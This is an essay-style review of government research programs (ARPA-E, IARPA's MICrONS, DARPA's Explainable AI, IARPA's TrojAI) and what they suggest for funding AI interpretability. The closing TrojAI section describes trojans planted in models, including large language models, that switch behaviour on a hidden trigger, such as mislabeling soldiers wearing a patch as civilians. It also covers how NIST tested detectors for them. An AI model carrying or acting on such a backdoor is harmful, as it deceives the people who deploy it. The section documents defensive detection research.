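Researchers decided where to apply and ARPA-E's directors decided whom to fund, so projects were not assigned at random. The same directors then helped the teams they had picked. An ambitious team might have patented just as much with money from another office. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) suggests that agencies test their methods with randomised experiments. For example, an agency could set aside the proposals on which a director and the reviewers disagree, fund half by lottery and follow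 both halves for ten years.

The rare successes that are supposed to justify the ARPA model would be hard to detect even in a good experiment. If one project in a thousand transforms an industry, a portfolio of 234 projects has a 79 per cent chance of containing none. If a better selection method doubled that rate, the chance would still be 63 per cent. Counting breakthroughs would therefore reveal little about which method was better, and researchers count papers and patents instead.

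Program directors' choices are also hard to evaluate because new technologies can take decades to succeed. The National Academies note that magnetic tape and disks took more than forty years to store more data per dollar than printed paper. Their committee examined ARPA-E's 63 electricity storage projects, which had produced 115 papers and 22 patents. By the end of 2016, four of the companies had a mass-manufactured product on the market, but it was not always clear that ARPA-E had funded the technology in it. The committee concluded that the agency "is not failing and is not in need of reform", as Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports, and warned that pressure for short-term successes could damage it. The committee based its conclusion on how the agency works and on early signs of progress, since no project had yet transformed the energy industry.

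### What could apply to interpretability

The findings on selection could plausibly apply to interpretability. Because interpretability researchers disagree about what the parts of a network are, reviewers from rival camps may give the same proposal very different scores. Ranking by average score would tend to eliminate such proposals, whereas a director could fund one from each camp. ARPA-E's experience suggests that a director can do this without an obvious loss of short-term output, but it does not show that the director would pick the right camp.

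Active revision should be at least as useful in interpretability as in energy, because a new model can make a three-year plan obsolete. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) later used a similar freedom to revise its plans when it stopped a funding call. But revision is safer in energy because hardware has physical measures of performance. BEEST's targets were batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. Outsiders can weigh a battery and measure the energy it delivers, so they can see how much the program has given up if a director lowers the target to 170 watt-hours per kilogram.

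An interpretability director has no such scale. Suppose a team misses a milestone that requires its explanations to predict how a model will behave, and the director replaces it with one based on whether readers find the explanations convincing. The project might turn from red to green even though the explanations are no better. To guard against this, a program could record the reason for every milestone change and have its test and evaluation team keep scoring the original milestone.

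ARPA-E's figures for patents and start-ups are the least applicable to interpretability. A frontier lab can adopt a published interpretability method without a patent or a new company, so a program could succeed and still look poor by both measures. A program could also look successful by its number of papers even if the explanations in them fail on the next model.

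## IARPA's MICrONS: mapping a piece of brain in order to learn how it computes

In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a $100 million program called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) to explain how a biological neural network computes. Researchers studied about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. The program produced the largest combined record of brain activity and wiring so far, but a much less complete account of what the brain does with that wiring.

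### Aim, teams and milestones

IARPA wanted MICrONS to lead to better AI. People can learn a pattern from a few examples and recognise it despite distortion and noise, and computers were much worse at this. IARPA's summary of the program, *MICrONS*, describes a plan to close the gap by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. Researchers would measure a piece of cortex, work out how it represents images and learns from them, and use the same methods in software. The plan came from the program manager, Jacob Vogelstein. *Unlocking the secrets of the brain's intelligence to develop smarter technologies* (2016) describes him as a neuromorphic engineer, someone who models computers on the nervous system.

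Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA had recruited three teams, led by David Cox at Harvard, Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon and Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine. IARPA's summary, written after the program ended, names only Baylor, Princeton and the Allen Institute for Brain Science as main performers, and doesn't explain why Harvard and Carnegie Mellon are not listed.

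IARPA planned the program to last five years, in three phases, and divided the work into three areas. The first combined machine learning with recordings of active neurons, the second covered anatomy, and the third turned the anatomical images into a wiring diagram and matched it to the recordings. IARPA (2015) required any team bidding on an area to cover all of it, so the groups that wrote algorithms also had to record neurons. Milestones generally fell at the end of a phase or with a major deliverable, and smaller "waypoints" in between showed whether a team was on course.

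IARPA assessed both how well each algorithm performed and how closely it followed the brain. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the phases led up to challenges in which algorithms had to classify things, judge how similar they were, generalise from examples and recognise an object despite changes in its appearance. Sandia National Laboratories and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were the testing partners. IARPA assessed the second criterion, "neural fidelity", using the program's biological data and a written report from each team. It needed this criterion because an algorithm can recognise objects well without resembling the cortex. Unlike the recognition tests, the assessment of neural fidelity had no answer key, because nobody knew the cortex's algorithms.

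### From a living mouse to a wiring diagram

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something too ambitious to be worth asking for. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how three laboratories came close to achieving this.

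The work began at Baylor in March 2018 with a mouse whose excitatory neurons, which prompt other neurons to fire, carried a protein that glows when the cell is active. In each of 14 sessions over about a week, the mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual environment. A microscope recorded activity from an estimated 75,909 neurons. Six clips appeared ten times in every session so the researchers could check whether a neuron responded consistently.

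The Allen Institute then cut the same tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Staff watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if they were about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices. Researchers at Princeton aligned the photographs and used image-recognition networks to trace each cell from slice to slice and mark the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. The resulting map contained more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. Checks against hand-marked samples indicated that 96 per cent of the synapses marked by the networks were real and that the networks had found 89 per cent of those present.

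The software traced dendrites, the branches that receive signals, very well. It often lost track of axons, the thinner fibres that carry signals away, so people had to reconnect the pieces. By September 2024 the consortium had made more than a million corrections, some of them automatically, but had proofread the axons of only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons in the main part of the volume. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon corrections a week, and an extensive axon needs 100 to 1,000. At 500 corrections a week and 100 per neuron, one person would need more than 300 years to finish the rest. Bae and colleagues call the result a first draft of what Crick had described.

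Finally, the researchers had to find the recorded neurons in the sliced tissue. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, using cell bodies and blood vessels as landmarks, and software matched more with somewhat lower accuracy.

### A wiring rule and a predictive model

The main results appeared in *Nature* and related journals in April 2025, almost four years after the program ended. Earlier studies of small pieces of cortex had found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. In one of these papers, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that this "like-to-like" rule also holds between layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

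The study started from 148 proofread neurons and compared each neuron's partners with bystanders, whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the neuron's axon but formed no synapse with it. The partners' responses were more similar to those of the starting neuron. The bystanders are a strong baseline because they make it possible to separate a preference for similar neurons from the tendency of neighbours to connect. Similarity in what two neurons respond to predicts a synapse between them, but similarity in where in the visual field they respond generally does not.

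The rule explains only a little of the wiring. Among connected pairs of neurons, for example, the correlation between response similarity and synapse size was 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. Incomplete axons may have hidden some connections and made the rule look weaker than it is. All the wiring data come from one mouse, so the rule's strength in other animals is uncertain.

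The researchers also could not test what the rule does for the mouse's vision, since they could not cut connections in a dead brain. Instead, they trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. It developed like-to-like connections during training, and removing these reduced its accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that like-to-like connections help the cortex process images, but the direct evidence is from the artificial network.

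Other papers in the set found that some kinds of inhibitory neurons, which quieten their neighbours, connect only to certain types of cell. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist outside the project, told The New York Times (2025) that finding such rules "is a win" because the brain had seemed much messier.

The second major result is a model that predicts the cortex's activity. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice, then adapted it to the MICrONS mouse. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted so that 1.0 is the best any model could achieve given the noise in the recordings. On videos it had not seen, its median score ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for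 models trained on a single session. In additional mice, the same method also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although the training had included only natural videos.

The model can predict cases it has not seen, and it works across animals and types of image. However, it is a deep neural network, and Ding and colleagues write that they treat it "as a black box". Neuroscientists now have a second network to explain, although they can run as many experiments on it as they like.

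### What became of the better algorithms

IARPA reports that in mid-2019 MICrONS produced the first proof of concept that an algorithm informed by the brain could outperform the state of the art. By the end of the program, it says, the research teams had delivered algorithms that handled noise better in difficult visual tasks. These results are much less than the program originally aimed for, which was human-like learning from a few examples.

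*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), which IARPA funded, is the published work that best fits the agency's description. Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 photographs and calculated how similar the neurons' responses were for each pair. They then trained an image classifier and penalized it when it represented two images as more alike or less alike than the mouse's brain did. On the noisiest images, the classifier was right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for an ordinary one. It also resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes, better than the ordinary classifier did, but much less well than networks trained specifically to resist them. Li and colleagues said it was unclear which aspects of the brain's representation produced the benefit, and called this the most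 important question.

Later work suggested that this robustness did not depend on mouse data. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlapped with the first, found that the mouse data had largely taught the classifier to rely on coarse shapes instead of fine detail. Blurring images before classifying them also made a network more robust. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) replaced the mouse data with labels made by comparing each pair of images pixel by pixel and marking the pair as similar, opposite or unrelated. The resulting classifiers were about as robust as the ones trained on mouse data, and were vulnerable to the same type of attack.

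The gain in robustness was therefore real, but it did not beat a simple baseline. The mouse experiments may still have been a useful source of ideas, since Attias and colleagues took most of their method from the 2019 work. But that work used only recordings of activity, not the wiring diagram, which was the expensive part of the program.

IARPA had designed MICrONS so that each side's results would guide the other's next step, but the timetable left the teams little time to learn anything from the full diagram before their final algorithms were due. Baylor recorded the mouse two years into the program, and MICrONS Explorer's *About the MICrONS Project* dates the public release of the data to July 2021, when the IARPA project formally ended.

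### Paying for measurement and paying for explanation

MICrONS funded both measurement, which produces instruments and data, and explanation, which produces an account of how a system works. Milestones for measurement can be physical, such as the volume of tissue imaged or the share of synapses that software detects. A program can set milestones for explanation only if it has decided what the account should predict. The measurement half of MICrONS had a clear target, which Sebastian Seung of Princeton described to GeekWire in 2016 as reconstructing a volume more than 1,000 times larger than before. The explanatory half relied on recognition tests, which a team could pass without explaining the cortex, and on judgements of neural fidelity, which were harder to make.

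The measurement was a real advance, judging by its use outside the program. Bae and colleagues report that tools developed for MICrONS helped other researchers complete the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) now pays for a service that lets scientists request proofreading of the neurons relevant to their own research. The NIH has also supported BossDB, a data store built for the program, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Many of the MICrONS researchers have moved on to a plan to map an entire mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than the piece MICrONS mapped. Davi Bock, a neuroscientist outside the project, told The New York Times that this was "totally doable", though Congress had already cut the budget that supports it.

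Many neuroscientists think that understanding the brain starts with mapping it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Published a detailed map of the connections between brain cells in mice* (2025), Rafael Yuste of Columbia University compares the results to one of many bricks in a huge building, and the work of large consortia to the sequencing of the human genome. The wiring diagram of the fly's central brain offers some support for this view. Scientists had previously described only a fifth of the neuron types in it, so the map revealed many more that needed explaining.

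The opposing view is that more data does not bring understanding. Artificial networks are good evidence for this, since they remain opaque even to engineers who have the equivalent of a perfect wiring diagram and perfect recordings. MICrONS supports a modest version of the view that more data helps. The map allowed researchers to test a wiring rule at a scale that smaller samples did not permit, but the rule describes which neurons connect, and researchers have not yet learned from it how to build a better vision system.

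A program for AI interpretability would still start from a much better position than MICrONS did. Its researchers could read every weight and activation without slicing or proofreading. They could also change them, which matters more for explanation. A researcher who suspects that a connection makes a chatbot refuse a request can remove the connection, repeat the request and compare the answers, while Ding and colleagues had to use a stand-in for the mouse. Some measurement would still need public money, notably shared infrastructure for researchers who lack access to large models or the computers to run them. But a milestone that counted how many parts of a model a team had catalogued would reward the kind of work that MICrONS did well, in a field where the raw data is already easy to collect.

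## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021: explanations for users

DARPA's Explainable AI program, or XAI, ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. About 12,700 people took part in the experiments. The program produced better ways to test explanations on users, but no method that suited every user and no way to tell which team's explanations had worked best.

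### An explanation for the analyst

Program manager David Gunning aimed the program at end users, who depend on an AI system's decisions and need to know the reasons for them. DARPA's solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives two examples. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that often raises false alarms, and has to decide which recommendations deserve more of her time. A test operator has to judge whether an autonomous system can handle a mission its designers did not plan for.

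The program's name reflects this choice. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) says that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted systems that people would understand through effective explanations, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. An engineer looking for a fault can use a table of activations that would mean nothing to the analyst. The engineer can also check an explanation by changing the network and seeing what happens. The analyst usually can't, so a clear but wrong explanation may do her more harm than no explanation.

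DARPA also assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a deep neural network. The graph that DARPA used to illustrate this was labelled "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the positions on it. The agency wanted to give future developers a range of options along the trade-off, and suggested three ways to create them:

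- "Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to describe what the first one is doing.
- "Interpretable models" replace the network with something more transparent, such as a short list of rules.
- "Model induction" treats the system as a black box, observes how its outputs vary with its inputs, and fits a simpler model to the results.

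In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, the eleven teams DARPA chose would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year. Every team had to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. Universities, including Berkeley, Oregon State and Rutgers, led seven of the teams, and Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

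### The evaluation DARPA planned and the one it ran

The solicitation divided the work into two phases. For the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on problems it chose itself. For the next 30 months, all the teams would work on common problems that the evaluator set in two areas: classifying events in video and other data, and controlling a simulated autonomous system. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface to provide a baseline.

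DARPA listed five things to measure: users' satisfaction with an explanation, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task, whether they trusted the system appropriately, and, for "extra credit", whether they could correct its mistakes. Each team had to demonstrate its system in each evaluation. The solicitation included dates for the milestones but no target scores for how much the explanations should help.

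DARPA then gave up the common problems. Gunning's slides from November 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still included them and listed candidates such as the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator and answering questions about images. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator". The program's managers and evaluator later published a retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. They write that it quickly became clear that exploring a variety of approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable.

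The decision was reasonable, because Rutgers explained a classifier by showing the user well-chosen training examples, while Oregon State explained the moves of a game-playing agent, and few tasks would have been fair to both. But it made the teams' results impossible to compare. Suppose one team's explanations raise users' accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent on photographs, and another's raise it from 80 to 85 per cent on drone missions. The first gain is larger, but the second task left less room for improvement, so nobody can tell which explanations were better. DARPA's first speech program ended with the same problem, and the second solved it with a shared test. XAI could have kept one common task alongside the teams' own problems.

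The psychology team was supposed to provide another common measure. DARPA asked it to summarise existing theories of explanation in the first year, then turn them into a computational model to predict how well a given explanation would work. The team would check the predictions against the other teams' results each year. A successful model could have scored all eleven systems without recruiting participants. Gunning and colleagues call this goal "a bridge too far". The team produced descriptive models instead, such as a diagram of how an explanation changes a user's understanding of the system, which in turn affects the user's performance and trust. The diagram helped teams decide what to measure, but nobody could use it to calculate which of two explanations was better.

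In the final year the Naval Research Laboratory's group, led by Eric Vorm, introduced an "explanation scoring system" that scored the design of each team's user study, including the task, the choice of participants, the hypothesis and the analysis. The laboratory could therefore compare how carefully the teams had run their experiments, but not how much their explanations had helped users.

Differences in supervision made the teams' results even harder to compare. Researchers guided about 1,900 of the 12,700 participants through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Unsupervised studies reach many people cheaply, but supervised ones allow harder tasks and let researchers notice when someone misunderstands the instructions. A difference between two teams' results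 might come from how closely their participants paid attention.

Gunning left midway through the program, and Matt Turek took over in 2019. The plan for common problems seems to have weakened before the handover, since Gunning was still a DARPA program manager when he published the looser description.

### Three experiments at Oregon State

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a series of Oregon State user studies in which people without training in AI had to judge whether they would want an agent to play a strategy game for them.

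The first experiment compared types of explanation. The researchers built a simple game in which an AI agent controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. They divided 124 people into four groups. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps marking where the agent was supposedly focusing, a third saw bars showing the agent's predicted reward for each choice, and the fourth saw both maps and bars. In a two-hour session, participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing the decision and any explanation. At the end, they wrote how they thought the agent worked.

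Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's decisions more than the saliency maps did, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. The experiment also found no evidence that any group improved with practice. This is discouraging, because people who were learning how the agent worked should have become better at predicting it. With about 31 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

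Dodge and colleagues suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its game. They built a second agent that planned by predicting future states of the game, and displayed its plans as a branching tree. Eleven students saw this tree, and eleven others saw explanations of an agent that did not look ahead. The first group made 48 comments that drew on the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, and the second group made 20. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because the full tree gave the first group more to comment on and comments were counted whether or not they were right.

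The third experiment tested a procedure for using explanations. Dodge and colleagues adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise. The user first says what the agent should do, then watches what it does, explains why, and records what to learn from the decision. The researchers gave two groups of experienced players the same explanations and asked them to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. The group that also followed the review procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

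The researchers checked these reports against ten known flaws. The review group found more of the ten, and a larger share of its reports described real flaws, so it was not just reporting more problems. Because both groups saw the same explanations, the gain must have come from the procedure. No group used the procedure without explanations, so the explanations' own contribution is unknown. This is still one of the program's most useful findings, because anyone with an explanation tool can adopt the procedure without changing the tool.

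### How a saliency map works, and what happens when the weights are random

Several XAI teams used saliency maps. The simplest kind starts from the number that an image classifier calculates for each possible label, such as "bird". For every pixel, the software works out how much the bird score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is called the gradient, and the map shows pixels with large gradients as bright:

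map(x) = ∂S/∂x

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the network's score is 3 × left + 0.5 × right. The gradient map, which shows how much the score changes as each pixel gets brighter, is (3, 0.5), so it marks the left pixel as more important. A common variation multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. If the left pixel's brightness is 0.1 and the right pixel's is 1, this map is (0.3, 0.5), which marks the right pixel as more important. Both maps are correct, but the first measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and the second measures how much each pixel contributes to it. A user who sees only the finished map is unlikely to know which of these it shows.

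Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), a team based mainly at Google Brain, proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. After each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals.

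| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score for each pixel | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline of the object remains, but positive and negative values no longer match the original |
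| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference | Same as gradient × input |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Map barely changes |

The two-pixel example shows how an outline can survive. If a pixel's value is zero, its gradient multiplied by its value is zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore appear in the map even if the network has learned nothing about digits. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a neural network. Its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

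The second test shuffled the labels of the training images. A network trained on these images can memorise the wrong labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. The Guided Backprop map for this network still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had recognised it.

Later work supported the principle but cast doubt on the verdicts about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) pointed out that the original images mostly contained a single object. The map for a random network might highlight a digit because nothing else is there, and the correct map would highlight the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided Backprop now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and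 both objects for the random one. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) likewise found that, for images of pneumonia and collapsed lungs, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps depended on the weights. The results also depend on the similarity measure. By one measure in the original experiments, GradCAM's maps stayed about as similar to the unaltered maps as those of the two methods that failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods the similarity scores did not match the visual impression.

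Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier. The test should be used to reject bad explanations, since a map that ignores the weights can't explain what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a method could produce a different meaningless picture for every network and still pass.

The test appeared in October 2018, the same autumn as XAI's first formal evaluations, and it needed no human participants. DARPA could have required explanation methods to pass it before they entered a user study. This would not have ruled out all saliency maps, since GradCAM, which Raytheon BBN's team had planned to use, passed. The requirement would have let each team easily discover that an explanation had little to do with the model before asking hundreds of people whether they liked it.

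### Network dissection and what DARPA paid for

One method associated with XAI dealt directly with a network's internal workings. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for individual units in image networks that responded to recognisable concepts such as lamps or wheels. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared those places with the labels for every concept:

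overlap score = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 1,000, and the two areas share 80, the score is 80 / 1,920, or about 4.2 per cent. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 4 per cent, so this one would be a lamp detector. The threshold is lenient, but they report that changing it did not alter the ranking of the networks.

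They also tested whether random combinations of units would match concepts as well as the original units did. They mixed a layer of 256 units into random combinations that preserved all the information, so that the rest of the network could undo the mixing and classify images exactly as before. The number of different concepts matched by a unit fell by 80 per cent. The mixed network is a good baseline because it differed only in how it arranged its information. The fall shows that the original matches were not just what any combination of units would have produced.

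Raters judged 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the deepest layer to be descriptive, compared with 91 per cent of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

The method misses any concept outside the labelled collection, and any that several units represent together. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in the best-performing network, only a small fraction of units scored above 4 per cent for any concept. It also argues that a match does not show what the unit does. A unit may respond to wheels without helping the network recognise bicycles, and a researcher would have to remove the unit to find out.

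DARPA's program did not fund the invention of network dissection. Bau and colleagues posted their paper in April 2017, a month before XAI began, and thanked the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship and several companies, but not XAI. By November, Gunning was presenting the method as part of the program. One of its inventors, Antonio Torralba of MIT, had joined Raytheon BBN's team, which wanted to label a network's units so that a system's explanation could list the wheels and handlebars by which it had recognised a bicycle.

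XAI did help fund the next stage, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version that acknowledges a contract from the program alongside other funding. It tracks how units change when a network trained to recognise objects is retrained to recognise scenes. Of the 256 units in one layer, 139 kept detecting the same concept, while one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. The paper also explains individual predictions by listing the units that contributed most. For one photograph that the network labelled "gardening", these included detectors for people, arms and potted plants.

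Gunning and colleagues list later uses of the method within XAI, including a version for networks that generate images. DARPA therefore contributed by recognising a promising method early and paying for its development, which is a large part of a program manager's job. It is uncertain how much difference this made, since the MIT group had other funders and might have done the same work without DARPA.

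Researchers still disagree about whether most units in a network have one main job. Those who believe in superposition turned to sparse autoencoders to find concepts spread across many units, which network dissection would miss. Cammarata argued in 2026 that most units do have one main job, which is closer to what Bau and colleagues found in 2017. Bau went on to lead the National Deep Inference Fabric, a public service that lets researchers access the inside of large models.

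### Did the program succeed?

XAI found no general method of explanation, which is a common complaint about the program. This alone does not make it a failure, because DARPA had asked for a range of techniques from the start. Gunning and colleagues agree that no universal solution exists, and compare the problem to that of a doctor who has to explain the same diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

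A more damaging criticism is that the evaluation concentrated on users and gave much less attention to whether explanations were faithful to the model. None of the five measures in the solicitation directly compared an explanation with the network's computation. An outline of a tank may convince an analyst that the software recognised the tank, and so raise her satisfaction and trust, when the software actually relied on the muddy field around it.

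Defenders can answer that DARPA wanted to measure *appropriate* trust, which includes knowing when to reject the system's advice. If the test included tanks on roads, where the software fails, an analyst misled by the outline would do badly. Users also had to predict what the system would do next, as a measure of their understanding. A user study can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation, but only if its designers include the right failures, and the result may still not show whether the explanation or the user was at fault.

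The improvement in user studies is the best evidence of success. Gunning and Aha describe a design that compared people who received full explanations with people who received partial ones, none, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. This separates the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of a better model. Gunning and colleagues also found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, which supports DARPA's decision to require mixed teams. The psychology team remained interested in testing after the program ended. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members' publications up to 2023, including one on the minimum rigour needed to evaluate people working with AI.

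The program also produced evidence against its starting assumption that making a model more explainable tends to make it less accurate. Gunning and colleagues report cases in which training a system to explain itself improved its performance, perhaps because the explanations gave it more information to learn from. They do not expect this to happen every time, but these cases mean developers should test for a trade-off before accepting a less accurate model.

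Their other claims of success are harder to verify. They describe XAI as a catalyst for research inside and outside the program, but interest in the subject was already growing as neural networks spread, and Adebayo and colleagues' test came from a company laboratory. They also collected the teams' code, papers and lessons in a public toolkit. They expected it to be of broad interest but gave no figures for how many people used it.

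## IARPA's TrojAI: hidden tests, leaderboards and detectors that did not carry over

Unlike DARPA's XAI program, IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, gave every team the same test, with known answers. A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The program's testers trained thousands of models, about half of them with trojans, and research teams wrote software to identify the ones with trojans. The best detectors did well on the hidden models in most rounds of testing, but some did much worse on models made in a slightly different way.

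### A question with a known answer

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A trojan could make it label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The classifier would still pass an ordinary accuracy test if none of the test photographs showed the patch.

IARPA was worried about finished models that an agency buys or downloads without seeing how they were trained. Its fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) gives the program's aim as detecting trojans in completed systems before deployment. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes four groups that worked on the program, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of model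 and to removing trojans.

NIST, which had scored DARPA's speech recognition tests decades earlier, ran the evaluation. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) outlined the procedure in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* when the program began. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container. NIST ran the container on models withheld from the teams and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The container had no internet access, and a team could submit a new one roughly every 12 hours. Groups without an IARPA contract could also enter.

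NIST withheld the test models from the teams because IARPA wanted automatic detectors, and researchers who had the models might have worked out the answers by hand. This made the task much harder for the teams, since research code usually runs with its author watching and a container has to work unattended on someone else's computer.

Each round had a public training set, with labels showing which models had trojans, and a hidden test set. Most rounds also had a second hidden set, the holdout, which let NIST check whether a team had tuned its detectors to the test set by submitting dozens of them and watching its score.

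The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers, with 1,000 training models and 100 test models. Later rounds covered models that judge the sentiment of text, answer questions, find objects in pictures, play simple games or recognise malware. The first round on large language models came in April 2024, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models. It had 12 training models, 12 test models and no holdout. The training sets shrank partly because IARPA wanted methods that need few examples, and partly because good test models became harder to make as they grew larger.

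Across all rounds the testers prepared 19,264 models. The trojans had to activate reliably, and the clean models had to be accurate, because a detector can mistake a badly trained model for a trojaned one. More than 28,000 other models were spare or failed these requirements. NIST later released them in a collection called *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warning that they might be unfit for their stated purpose. Some of these rejected models were later used in the program's most revealing test.

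### Ranking models and estimating probabilities

For each model, a detector output a probability that the model contained a trojan. TrojAI scored these probabilities in two ways.

Cross-entropy measures how much probability the detector gave to the correct answer:

cross-entropy for one model = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

The detector's score is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on that model. At 0.5 it scores 0.69, and at 0.001 it scores 6.9, so one confident mistake can outweigh many correct answers.

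ROC-AUC is the share of pairs, each with one trojaned and one clean model, in which the detector gives the trojaned model the higher probability. It depends only on the order of the probabilities. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose two detectors examine the same six models:

| Model | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned 1 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Trojaned 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
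| Clean 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Trojaned 3 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Clean 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Clean 3 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| **ROC-AUC** | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| **Cross-entropy** | 0.41 | 1.31 |

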